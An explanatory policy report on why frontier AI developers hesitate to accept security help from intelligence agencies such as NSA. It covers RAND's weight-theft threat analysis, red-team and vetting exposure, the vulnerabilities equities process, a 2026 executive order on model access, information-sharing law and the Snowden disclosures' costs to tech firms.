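# Why frontier AI developers are wary of close security partnerships with intelligence agencies

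## The security help states offer AI developers, and how developers have responded

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They most need to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Foreign states have good reason to try to steal them. A developer's own government can help it resist, because its intelligence agencies watch those states and know a good deal about how they break into networks. This security help covers briefings on threats, simulated attacks on the developer's network and checks on its staff.

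Accepting the help has drawbacks for a developer. The agency may see into its models and data, customers may lose trust in its product, nationality rules may limit whom it can employ, and the government may later turn requests into orders. These drawbacks matter beyond the companies because a government could offer security help as an inducement, meaning a benefit that makes a developer join or stay in a safety agreement. An inducement will persuade nobody if it has little net value, which is its worth to the developer after all the drawbacks are counted. Developers have written little in public about these drawbacks. Much of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from military contracts, the civilian testing of AI models, and the history of older technology firms.

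### Why a company may be unable to stop a state alone

The standard account of the threat is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. It concentrates on the weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of developing a model. Reproducing a frontier model without them takes the data, the algorithms and the computing power. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training), which they may be able to infer from the weights, and computers to run the model on.

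Anthropic (2025) also argued in a letter to the White House on 6 March 2025 that a single model theft could seriously undermine US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, because the stolen model would give China what those chips could have produced. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* says China could use such a model for military purposes, to search for zero-days (software flaws unknown to the software's maker) and to train the next generation of Chinese models.

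RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and compiled 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, including unpatched software, bribery, planted job candidates and signals that leak from hardware. For each, they estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed. Eight were probably feasible for states but not for amateurs, criminals or insiders. But the estimates assume a target with the defences of an average technology company, and a frontier developer's defences are presumably stronger. The experts also agreed much less about states than about less capable attackers.

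However, two of RAND's reasons for thinking that states are hard to stop do not depend on the scores. First, a state can reuse the tools it builds, so each further attack takes few extra resources. Second, many of the national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that studies only the public record would therefore miss most of those attacks.

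RAND derived five security levels from this analysis, one for each class of attacker a developer might have to withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a system at Level 1 can hold off amateurs, Level 3 is for defending against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and Level 5 is for a developer that a state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write out requirements for Level 5, describes attackers at that level as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

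The main case for government help is that states have knowledge companies cannot buy, even if they can hire talented people and buy good equipment. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. But agency help does not guarantee security. Several US intelligence agencies come first in RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

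### What the help consists of

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND (2025) reviewed the security help the US government could offer AI developers. The services exist, but agencies built most of them for defence contractors and critical infrastructure. The RAND team recommends extending them to AI companies, so much of this help is still a proposal.

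**Threat briefings** can come from several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign signals intelligence and defends national security networks, has run an AI Security Center since 2023. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, and the FBI run their own information exchanges. A briefing may cover strategy, such as whether and how aggressively a given state is targeting AI models, the methods of a current campaign, or technical traces of an intrusion, such as hostile internet addresses. One industry expert told the RAND team that the government shares too much technical information, which companies can often get themselves, and too little that would guide an executive's decisions. Interviewees also found some of the information irrelevant and the number of agency contacts confusing.

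Even briefings, the lightest form of help, involve developers giving the government information about themselves. In the exchange that Mitch and colleagues sketch, intelligence agencies warn AI companies about a campaign of deceptive emails against them. The companies search their networks for traces and report back, even when they find nothing. A lead agency then removes the names and passes the findings to the intelligence agencies. The RAND team also lists internal security assessments and business plans, such as planned data centres abroad, as useful things for a developer to share.

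**Tearlines** are the parts of intelligence reports worded so that people without a security clearance (a government's permission to see classified information) may read them. The developer's whole security team can read and act on them, but the agency leaves out whatever might reveal its sources. Alternatively, the government can clear some of the developer's employees. Those employees can then work with the agency in more depth, but they may not repeat what they learn to uncleared colleagues. For example, an engineer could know exactly why a server needs replacing and be unable to tell the person who replaces it. Cleared employees also have to read the material in a specially protected room, which a young company may not have.

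**Red-team tests** are authorised simulated attacks on an organisation, usually carried out without warning its defenders. Developers already run these themselves or pay specialist firms to do so. NSA, CISA and the military services can add classified knowledge of how Chinese or Russian operators work, and they can spend longer on a test. CISA once spent eight months testing a single federal agency, whereas commercial engagements typically last two or three months. Of the kinds of help on offer, this one requires the developer to give up the most, because government testers enter its network and the government ends up with a ranked list of its weaknesses. The supply of testers is also a problem, because government red teams struggle to keep staff and CISA lost some of its testers to spending cuts in early 2025.

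**Purple-team tests** are simulated attacks in which attackers and defenders work openly together. Mitch and colleagues suggest them as a first step for a developer that hesitates over a full red-team test, because although the agency still sees the network, the developer's own staff can watch each move as it happens. These tests are less realistic, since defenders who expect an attack cannot find out whether they would have noticed a real intruder.

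**Staff vetting** could take at least three forms. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles federal clearances, could investigate employees in sensitive posts the way it investigates officials, and keep checking them against criminal, financial and terrorism databases. This option would be open only to US citizens. Alternatively, the agency could run a partial investigation and leave the decision to the developer. That might cover foreign nationals, but the agency would need new legal authority. In the simplest version, the developer submits a list of names and the government marks each one pass or fail. A comparable scheme for chemical plants identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

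In each version the developer hands over personal details of the people who work for it. The case for doing so is stronger for protecting research ideas than for protecting weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away a valuable technique, and network defences do little to prevent that.

### Intelligence agencies and civilian testers

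It matters a great deal which part of government offers the help. The NSA warns developers about foreign hackers, but it also gathers intelligence. This second role causes the trouble, because a company with hundreds of millions of users holds data that could interest the agency. Britain's GCHQ also has both roles. It collects signals intelligence, and it includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British companies on defence.

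The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the Commerce Department and tests AI models. The UK AI Security Institute does similar work within the British science ministry. Both mainly assess what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They do not spy, and their testing role does not include protecting model weights. Anthropic reported in its 2025 letter that it had run voluntary exercises with both institutes, but a developer's comfort with CAISI is at best indirect evidence of how it would feel about working with the NSA.

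The separation between CAISI and the intelligence agencies is not complete. In the same letter, Anthropic urged the government to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, consult the intelligence agencies when it designs national security tests. A developer that talks only to CAISI could therefore still face some questions shaped by an intelligence agency. Mitch and colleagues report a suggestion that CAISI become the single point of contact for developers, and reply that CISA or NSA may be better suited to intelligence work.

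A government that wants developers to sign a safety agreement could offer briefings, attack tests and vetting only to those that sign. It could also withdraw this help from any developer that left the agreement, which would give developers a reason to stay as well as to join.

OpenAI's economic blueprint, *AI in America*, proposes that government experts with access to classified threat intelligence work directly with developers on national security evaluations and safeguards. Developers would be protected from state laws on certain risks in return for co-operating, even though the security help could itself be seen as a benefit to them. The proposal also covers model testing and the exchange of information, so the legal protection is not offered for accepting threat intelligence alone. But it does suggest that OpenAI did not consider such help a sufficient incentive to join a voluntary scheme.

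### How wary developers are

It is only partly true that developers are wary of intelligence agencies. They have asked for intelligence and hired people who used to produce it, and their published reservations are mostly about what agencies might do with their models. The evidence comes from what developers say, what they do, and what outside analysts infer about them, which are easy to confuse but differ in strength. Developers' statements are plentiful but take little effort to make, and a letter to the White House is also lobbying. Their actions are stronger evidence because they cost money, although the motive is often unclear. Analysts' inferences are the weakest evidence, and the claim that developers are wary of security help itself relies heavily on them.

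#### What developers say

In a March 2025 letter proposing ideas for the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels through which AI developers and intelligence agencies could share threat intelligence. It also asked for joint monitoring of adversaries' capabilities and faster security clearances for people in the industry. The joint work was to include the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which would bring in GCHQ. Anthropic attached no reservations to these requests. When the plan appeared that July, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed its focus on safety testing and security coordination.

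OpenAI (2025) sent its proposals on 13 March, a week after Anthropic. It too asked for classified threat intelligence, including intelligence on economic espionage by China. It also asked the government to speed up facility clearances, which allow a company, rather than a person, to do classified work and can take a year or longer. This request had less to do with protection, because OpenAI wanted the clearances to build and supply custom models for national security agencies.

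When OpenAI asked for closer ties in 2025, it attached conditions. Participation would be "purely voluntary and optional", the government would strongly protect any company information it received, and the Commerce Department would oversee a single "front door" through which developers would reach the whole national security community. These terms show that OpenAI had considered the risks of being compelled to take part and of having its information exposed.

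Neither company's list of security requests includes a government test attack on its own network. Both lean towards help in which the agency gives the developer information, although Anthropic also wanted industry to share what it observes of malicious use. Leaving out test attacks doesn't mean the companies would refuse them, and they may have thought their own testers were good enough. Both letters predate the 2026 designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk (a US finding that a supplier endangers national security), and a company might word its requests differently now.

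The clearest reservation about a named agency concerns the use of models and arose from a military contract. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026 and amended it within days. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as NSA, would not use OpenAI's services, and any service to them would need a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that the additions followed widespread criticism of the contract's vague terms, and said that the company's muddled messages had only raised more questions. If public criticism prompted the exclusion, it is better evidence of OpenAI's concern about the public's reaction than of its concern about NSA. The evidence is also indirect, because a contract to supply models differs from an offer to help guard them.

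In July 2026 OpenAI published general rules, its Principles for National Security Partnerships. Under them, it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions (including the use of force) made without appropriate human judgment, or attempts to evade the law and its oversight. It may narrow, suspend or end a partnership with a government that persistently departs from the principles. OpenAI does not rule out intelligence operations as a category, and it declines to distinguish between offensive and defensive ones. The principles cover what governments do with OpenAI's models, but not what an agency may see or keep when it helps defend OpenAI.

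OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) shows some of the pressures behind the company's approach. OpenAI brought in David Kris, whom it describes as a leading national security expert, and held listening sessions across the company. It also reported new cyber partnerships with governments, including those of Australia and Poland, and a growing partnership with the UK on cyber, testing and evaluation. In the partnerships under its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, OpenAI helps states by giving government defenders its technology, which shows little about the help states give OpenAI.

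#### What developers do

AI developers have hired from the intelligence agencies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times investigation of November 2026. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran NSA. Anthropic had recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. The national security advisory council it set up in 2025 includes the former senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. Some of this comes from anonymous sources, but the senior appointments are public.

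A company averse to the intelligence world would be unlikely to recruit like this. But it can be comfortable with former intelligence officers and still be wary of their old agencies, since a former CIA officer on its payroll works for the company, while an NSA red team works for NSA. Hiring can partly substitute for the state's security help because the developer gains expertise without opening its network to the state. It doesn't provide current intelligence, which both companies asked for in 2025.

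Fear of foreign spies would also explain the hiring, whatever a company thought of its own government. Constantin quotes Anthropic's filing with the US financial regulator before its stock market listing, which said that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that the company expected more to try. The filing also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join. A developer with that problem needs people who know how spies recruit, and most of them trained at intelligence agencies.

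#### What analysts infer

The most specific statement that developers are wary of security help comes from outside the companies. Mitch and colleagues write that AI developers "may be hesitant" to let government red teams into their networks. They suggest that developers want to protect their intellectual property, have privacy obligations to their users, and worry that a test might disrupt their work or reveal a weakness that brings further government scrutiny. The concern about scrutiny seems the hardest to remove, because a private tester reports weaknesses to the client, while a government tester may work closely with regulators.

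The reasons are plausible and fit the gap in the 2025 requests. But the RAND team cites no interview or company document for the passage, even though its members had interviewed people in the industry, so they were right to write "may". Evidence from other sectors supports the passage only indirectly. Mitch and colleagues observe that concerns about trust and data privacy often reduce participation in schemes for sharing threat information, and they cite a 2019 survey in which fewer than a fifth of respondents named a government programme as their main source. Poor information could explain that figure as well as distrust could, and their own interviewees complained about the information. An account of an agency actually offering to test a developer's network, and of the developer's answer, would be better evidence.

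## What an agency can see of a developer's models, networks and user data

What an agency learns about a developer depends mainly on which help the developer accepts. The agency learns almost nothing about the company by giving it a briefing, but it can map the whole network during a red-team test that runs for months. Testing AI models is a separate activity, but it exposes the models themselves, and NSA gained a formal role in it in 2026.

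### What each form of help reveals

| Form of help | What leaves the developer | Who receives it | Limits on use and storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing or tearline | Names of those attending, and whatever their questions imply | The briefing agency | Little to use or keep |
| Reports on attacks | Hostile addresses, malicious software, details of intrusions | A lead agency, then intelligence agencies and other companies | The 2015 information-sharing law, where it applies |
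| Red-team test | Network layout, weaknesses, any data the testers reach | NSA, CISA or a military red team | Terms agreed before the test |
| Purple-team test | Much the same, but the developer's staff watch | The same agencies | Terms agreed before the test |
| Staff vetting | Names, or full personal histories | The federal clearance agency or another lead agency | Existing rules for clearances; none yet for lighter checks |
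| Model testing | Models, safeguards, sometimes internal guidance | CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute, and NSA under the 2026 arrangements | Agreements with each tester, mostly unpublished |

An agency learns very little about a developer by giving it a one-way briefing. It may learn something from the questions, since an engineer who asks about a flaw in one make of firewall has probably revealed that the company owns a firewall of that make. The agency learns even less from sending a tearline, because nobody has to reply to it.

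The agency learns more from reports on attacks, even if a lead agency removes the companies' names, as Mitch and colleagues propose. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative already works similarly. Companies volunteer unclassified reports of incidents and weaknesses, and CISA analyses and anonymises them before sharing them with others in industry. Removing names protects a frontier developer much less well than it protects one bank among thousands, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and a few technical details could let a competitor guess which one had the problem.

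CISA's eight-month test of a federal agency shows how much a red team can learn. According to CISA's July 2024 advisory, the testers got in through an unpatched web server and, separately, through phishing emails. They found unprotected administrator passwords, took over the agency's Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation. The agency's defenders noticed nothing during the first phase. A similar test at an AI developer could reach model weights, unpublished research and users' conversations, because someone at the company can log in to the computers that store them.

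The developer can reduce this exposure by putting user data out of bounds, or by planting a dummy file so that the testers can prove they could have reached the weights without touching them. But even if the testers copy nothing, they will know how the network is laid out and where it is weak. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree beforehand on the scope of the test and on how the agency may share its findings. They don't propose a date by which the agency must delete the findings. A developer would want one, because anyone who stole the findings from the agency could use them against the developer.

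Staff vetting has the same problem. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people, a theft that US officials linked to China. Such records can include a person's debts and relatives abroad, which would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to approach. A developer that submits only a list of names for a pass-or-fail check gives away much less, although the list still shows which employees hold sensitive posts. Mitch and colleagues say that developers and agencies would have to write clear rules on how the government uses, stores and protects the data.

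### Why a developer might refuse a red team

Mitch and colleagues at RAND say developers worry about intellectual property, users' privacy, disruption and further scrutiny. Some of these worries are easier to answer than others. On disruption, the RAND team points out that government testers have experience with sensitive and isolated networks and train under NSA-accredited standards. A contract that limits the test could address some of the concern about privacy and intellectual property.

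Another part of the same RAND study gives developers a further reason to be most wary of scrutiny. One of the four options it outlines would make security standards compulsory for developers of high-risk models. Government testers would attack a developer's network to check that it complied, and a developer that failed could face penalties or have to suspend operations. A developer that lets in a friendly red team today could reasonably expect a regulator to take an interest in the same weaknesses later.

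The purple-team test, RAND's suggested first step, eases some of these concerns. The developer's defenders can stop the attack before it disrupts anything, and they know which data the testers have seen. That should build trust. But the test does little to ease concerns about scrutiny, because the agency still learns the network's weaknesses.

The researchers held 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They acknowledge that they spoke with "relatively few current employees of AI labs", and that some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. Their published questions for industry cover which security measures are hard to adopt, what government help would be useful, and whether a bigger government role would have value, but not whether the company would let government testers in. An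 interviewee could have raised the subject unprompted, but the passage on hesitation has no citation. It is best read as an informed guess about what developers would worry about, and it doesn't show how many do or how strongly.

### When the same agency defends and spies

Developers have another reason to be cautious with NSA that doesn't apply to a private testing firm. Suppose an NSA red team enters a developer's network through an unknown flaw in a popular brand of firewall. The developer would want the manufacturer to fix the flaw quickly. But foreign ministries may use the same firewall, and NSA could use the flaw to collect intelligence from them until someone fixes it.

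NSA has kept some software flaws secret and reported others to the company affected. It reportedly exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before it warned Microsoft in early 2017. By then, hackers had stolen NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. They published the tool that April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to cripple computers around the world, including in British hospitals. In January 2020, NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit. Both cases involve an older technology firm, so they are indirect evidence about AI developers. No public case shows that NSA found a flaw while helping an AI developer and then kept it secret.

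The US government decides such questions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the White House published a charter in November 2017. The process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. It runs as follows:

1. The agency that holds the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing or withholding it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one working day. Those with an interest have five working days to agree or object.
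3. If the agencies cannot settle a disagreement, the Equities Review Board takes the case. Ten departments and agencies sit on it, including Commerce, Homeland Security, the CIA and the Defense Department, to which NSA belongs.
4. The board looks for consensus and otherwise votes by majority. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council.

The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely an attacker is to find the flaw and how much damage would follow. It weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing or military operations, and considers how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if people learned that the government knew about the flaw. It can also choose an option between full disclosure and silence, such as giving out advice that blocks an attack without describing the flaw. If the board decides to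 disclose, the government should tell the manufacturer within seven working days where possible. If it withholds the flaw, it must review the decision every year.

An agreement with a foreign government or a private supplier can restrict disclosure of a flaw, and so can a sensitive operation. In those cases the agency keeps its own record and reports the flaw directly to the board's chair. The process also excludes badly configured equipment and the misuse of ordinary features. Red teams often get in through such mistakes, so the developer would have to rely on the terms of the test to hear about them. The charter is older than modern chatbots, and it isn't clear whether a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would count as a flaw.

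No company has a seat on the board, although the Commerce Department can speak for business. Companies can also do little to check the results. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence has said that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had considered in earlier years, but did not say how many the government withheld.

AI developers now have a larger stake in this process, because their own models find flaws in other companies' software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. An executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to work with NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse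 for such flaws. The clearinghouse, which AI companies join voluntarily, is to find and confirm flaws and organise the repairs. Its purpose is defensive, but the order doesn't mention the equities process or forbid NSA to exploit a flaw while the manufacturer is still fixing it. A developer that contributes its model's discoveries would want a written answer on whether NSA may do so.

### What access to a model can mean

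An agency that asks for access to a model may want anything from an account to a copy of the weights. With an account, the agency can send the model questions and learn what it can do, but the model stays on the developer's computers. The developer can normally see how heavily the agency uses the model and can cut off its access. The developer may also be able to read the agency's questions, unless the contract prevents that.

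Testers often ask for more access than ordinary customers get. A tester checking whether a model could help make a biological weapon learns little if the model refuses to answer, so developers provide versions with weaker safeguards. They may also share the separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can do all this without the weights leaving the company, but a less restricted model is also more useful to the tester for hacking.

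An agency can also have the model installed in a government computing environment, which puts the weights on machines outside the developer's network. If the model runs on a classified network, the developer may be unable to monitor how the agency uses it. Special hardware can keep weights encrypted even from the people who run the machines, but Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet deployed such protection at the scale frontier models need.

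If the agency has its own copy of the weights, it can run the model as much as it likes, retrain it to remove the remaining safeguards, and make more copies. A partnership meant to prevent theft could also add to the risk of it, because a foreign state could then steal the weights from the agency as well as from the developer, and US intelligence agencies have been breached before.

Access to a model doesn't by itself let an agency see what other people have asked it, although a model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training data. An agency could obtain users' conversations through a red-team test, the terms of a contract (Anthropic's reported contract with the NSA has a clause on data) or a legal order under Section 702, the US law on foreigners' communications.

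### What civilian testers have received

Developers' work with CAISI, a civilian testing body, shows how much they will share with an agency that does not spy, but it is only indirect evidence of what they would share with NSA. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. In May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI also agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards.

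In 2025, OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, test models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models it uses to monitor safety, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Anthropic gave US and British testers its Claude models at several stages of development, along with the system it uses to detect attempts to get round their safeguards. Neither Reuters nor CyberScoop reports that a developer handed over users' conversations or model weights.

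US government testers found two flaws in OpenAI's systems that its engineers had first thought harmless, and government testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness so serious that the company rebuilt its safeguards. Anthropic concluded that government testers find more sophisticated weaknesses when they have deeper access. The same is probably true of network security, in which case a developer that limits what an agency can see also limits how much the agency can help.

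### NSA's part in testing since June 2026

The June executive order brought NSA into model testing. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NSA's director decides which models have reached that level, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA's director and others. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Because the test is classified, and the agencies share results with developers only "as appropriate", a developer may not learn exactly why its model qualified.

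The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires suitable terms for this access on confidentiality, security, intellectual property, use and disclosure. It doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that a draft in May had allowed for 90 days of access.

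For thirty days, the government can have a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws while the banks and utilities that might use it for defence are still waiting. The developer has little to worry about if the terms of use allow only testing, but if they also allow operations, NSA could look for flaws in foreign networks before the model reaches other defenders. The order leaves those terms to the framework and creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer would need a binding agreement of its own.

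The government has not published the framework. The participating companies know what it contains, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to an account posted by the AI Now Institute. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow at the institute, objected that the public cannot judge the tests or see who is shaping the rules. By 13 October the text was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could affect developers' work with the British institute.

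Some observers also worry about the choice of trusted partners. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* says the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, told The Register that officials could turn such arrangements against companies in conflict with the administration. So far there is no public example of this happening through the framework.

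"We want access to all the models," NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He confirmed that NSA had had many conversations with frontier developers, but he didn't name them or say whether any had given NSA an unreleased model. He also didn't specify the kind of access, so his remark doesn't show that NSA has asked for anyone's weights. The White House had told developers that the testing programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download.

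NSA's reported use of Mythos also mixes defence and intelligence. Officials told the New York Times that the agency was using the model experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. It was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Kosiba said people would always check that NSA's use complied with the law. That offers some reassurance about surveillance of Americans, but a developer might still object to foreign hacking that is legal.

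Defense One also reports that parts of NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over export controls. An agency that depends on a model has reason to seek a copy on its own machines to avoid such interruptions. The developer has reason to withhold that copy, since cutting off access is one of its few ways to enforce the terms.

### Legal limits on shared information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets the clearest limits on what the government may do with security information that a company volunteers. It covers technical details of threats, including attack methods and security flaws, and defenses against them. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to a threat. The government may then use the material for cybersecurity and a few other purposes, such as preventing deaths, protecting children and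 prosecuting espionage or the theft of trade secrets. General intelligence gathering is not a permitted purpose, although tracing a foreign hacker counts as cybersecurity.

The Act also bars agencies from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they may use it to inform new cybersecurity rules. This partly addresses the worry about scrutiny. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* lists further protections, including an exemption from freedom-of-information requests, limits on lawsuits over the sharing, and a guarantee that the company keeps its legal privilege. The Act also requires the government to limit how long it keeps the material and to promptly destroy anything it knows is irrelevant.

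A developer cannot use the Act to keep its information away from NSA. To get full protection from lawsuits, a company generally has to send its information through a system run by the Department of Homeland Security. Congress barred NSA and the rest of the Defense Department from running that system, but Homeland Security automatically passes what it receives to several other departments, including Defense.

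The Act also doesn't cover much of what a close partnership would reveal, such as model weights, business plans and staff lists, because these are not information about threats. It is unclear whether the Act covers a red team's findings, since the agency discovers them itself rather than receiving them from the company. Mitch and colleagues wanted Congress to make clear that the Act protects AI developers and to extend it to weaknesses specific to AI. For information the Act doesn't cover, a developer depends mostly on its contract. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, but it doesn't stop an agency from using that information internally.

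The 2015 Act may not last long either. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warned that the short renewals and occasional lapses made it hard for companies to plan. Companies may still share information during a lapse, but without the Act's protections. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that whatever they shared before the expiry stays protected.

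The Act's latest extension runs only to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders on 1 November in support. The Senate has yet to debate its own version. Another obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A developer signing a safety agreement for several years could not assume that the Act would last as long, so it would need equivalent protections in the agreement itself.

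## What the Snowden disclosures cost technology firms

A contract can limit what an agency does with a developer's information, but customers may not read or believe it. The fullest record of how customers react to a company's ties with an intelligence agency begins in June 2013, when journalists published the first of the secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had given them. The companies in those documents sold email, cloud storage, telephone lines and network equipment, so their experience is only indirect evidence about AI developers. Most of them also hadn't chosen to work with NSA, whereas a developer that accepts security help would be making that choice.

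### PRISM, MUSCULAR and what the companies denied

PRISM is an NSA programme that collects foreigners' emails, chats and files from American internet companies. The Guardian and the Washington Post revealed it on 6 June 2013 and listed nine companies, including Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook and Apple. An NSA slide described the material as coming directly from the companies' servers, which suggested that analysts could search the servers at will. Page and Drummond, Google's chief executive and chief legal officer, denied this the next day in *What the ...?* (2013), writing that the government had neither direct access nor a "back door" to Google's data centres. They said they had not heard of PRISM until the day before, and that Google gave governments user data only in accordance with the law.

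The slide and the denial conflicted less than they appeared to. Under PRISM, the government sends a company an identifier such as an email address, and a legal order obliges the company to hand over that account's communications. Google could comply without giving NSA a login to its servers, and without knowing the agency's name for the programme. But the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, did not publish a full explanation until July 2014, and until then customers had to guess. Bekker (2013) wrote in August of that year that people were still hotly debating whether the companies' cooperation was "voluntary and broad or forced and narrow".

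Scheer's *Tech Companies Deny Secret Collaboration With NSA* quotes a report that the agency treated its partners' names as PRISM's most sensitive secret because it feared that they would withdraw if their involvement became public. Three of them, Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, supplied 98% of what the programme produced. Withdrawing would have been difficult, since Yahoo had already gone to court to challenge orders for user data and lost.

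NSA did not need the companies' help for MUSCULAR. On 30 October 2013 the Washington Post reported that NSA and GCHQ were secretly copying data from the fibre-optic links between Google's data centres and between Yahoo's. According to Iowa Public Radio's account, the documents reported 181,280,466 new records in 30 days, including details of who had emailed whom, as well as text, audio and video. The Christian Science Monitor covered Google's reaction under the headline *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*.

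The NSA was tapping Google and Yahoo while receiving data from both under PRISM, so complying with legal orders did not protect the companies from secret collection by the same agency.

Fewer of the documents concern companies that did more than the law required. The clearest examples are about AT&T. In documents that ProPublica and the New York Times published in 2015, NSA staff praised the company's "extreme willingness to help".

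A developer that invites an intelligence agency into its network can tell customers that it wanted protection from thieves. But it can't say that it had no choice, as a company under a legal order can, or that it didn't know, as a company tapped by the NSA can. Customers in 2013 did not always draw such distinctions. Daniel Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, observed that the leaks were damaging the reputations of even those cloud providers that had no part in PRISM.

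### The forecasts of 2013

*How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?* (Castro, 2013) gave the first widely quoted estimate of the damage, predicting that US cloud providers would lose a total of $21.5 billion to $35 billion from 2014 to 2016.

He started with forecasts of the cloud market outside the United States and of the share that US providers would hold. He expected that share to fall even without the disclosures, from 85% in 2014 to 75% in 2016. In his low case the disclosures reduced it to 65% by 2016, and in his high case to 55%. Each year's loss was the size of the foreign market multiplied by the extra fall in the US share. For 2016, the high case works out as:

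$113.9 billion × (75% − 55%) = $22.8 billion

That year accounts for about two-thirds of the high estimate, so Castro was predicting that customers would leave gradually and most of the harm would come three years after the leak.

Castro estimated the size of the fall from a survey that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran among its members in June and July 2013. Of the respondents outside the United States, 10% had cancelled a project with a US provider and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. Castro acknowledged that the data were thin. A customer that cancels one project may keep others, so the 10% figure does not mean that US providers lost 10% of the market. The members also answered within weeks of the first reports, when few people knew how PRISM worked.

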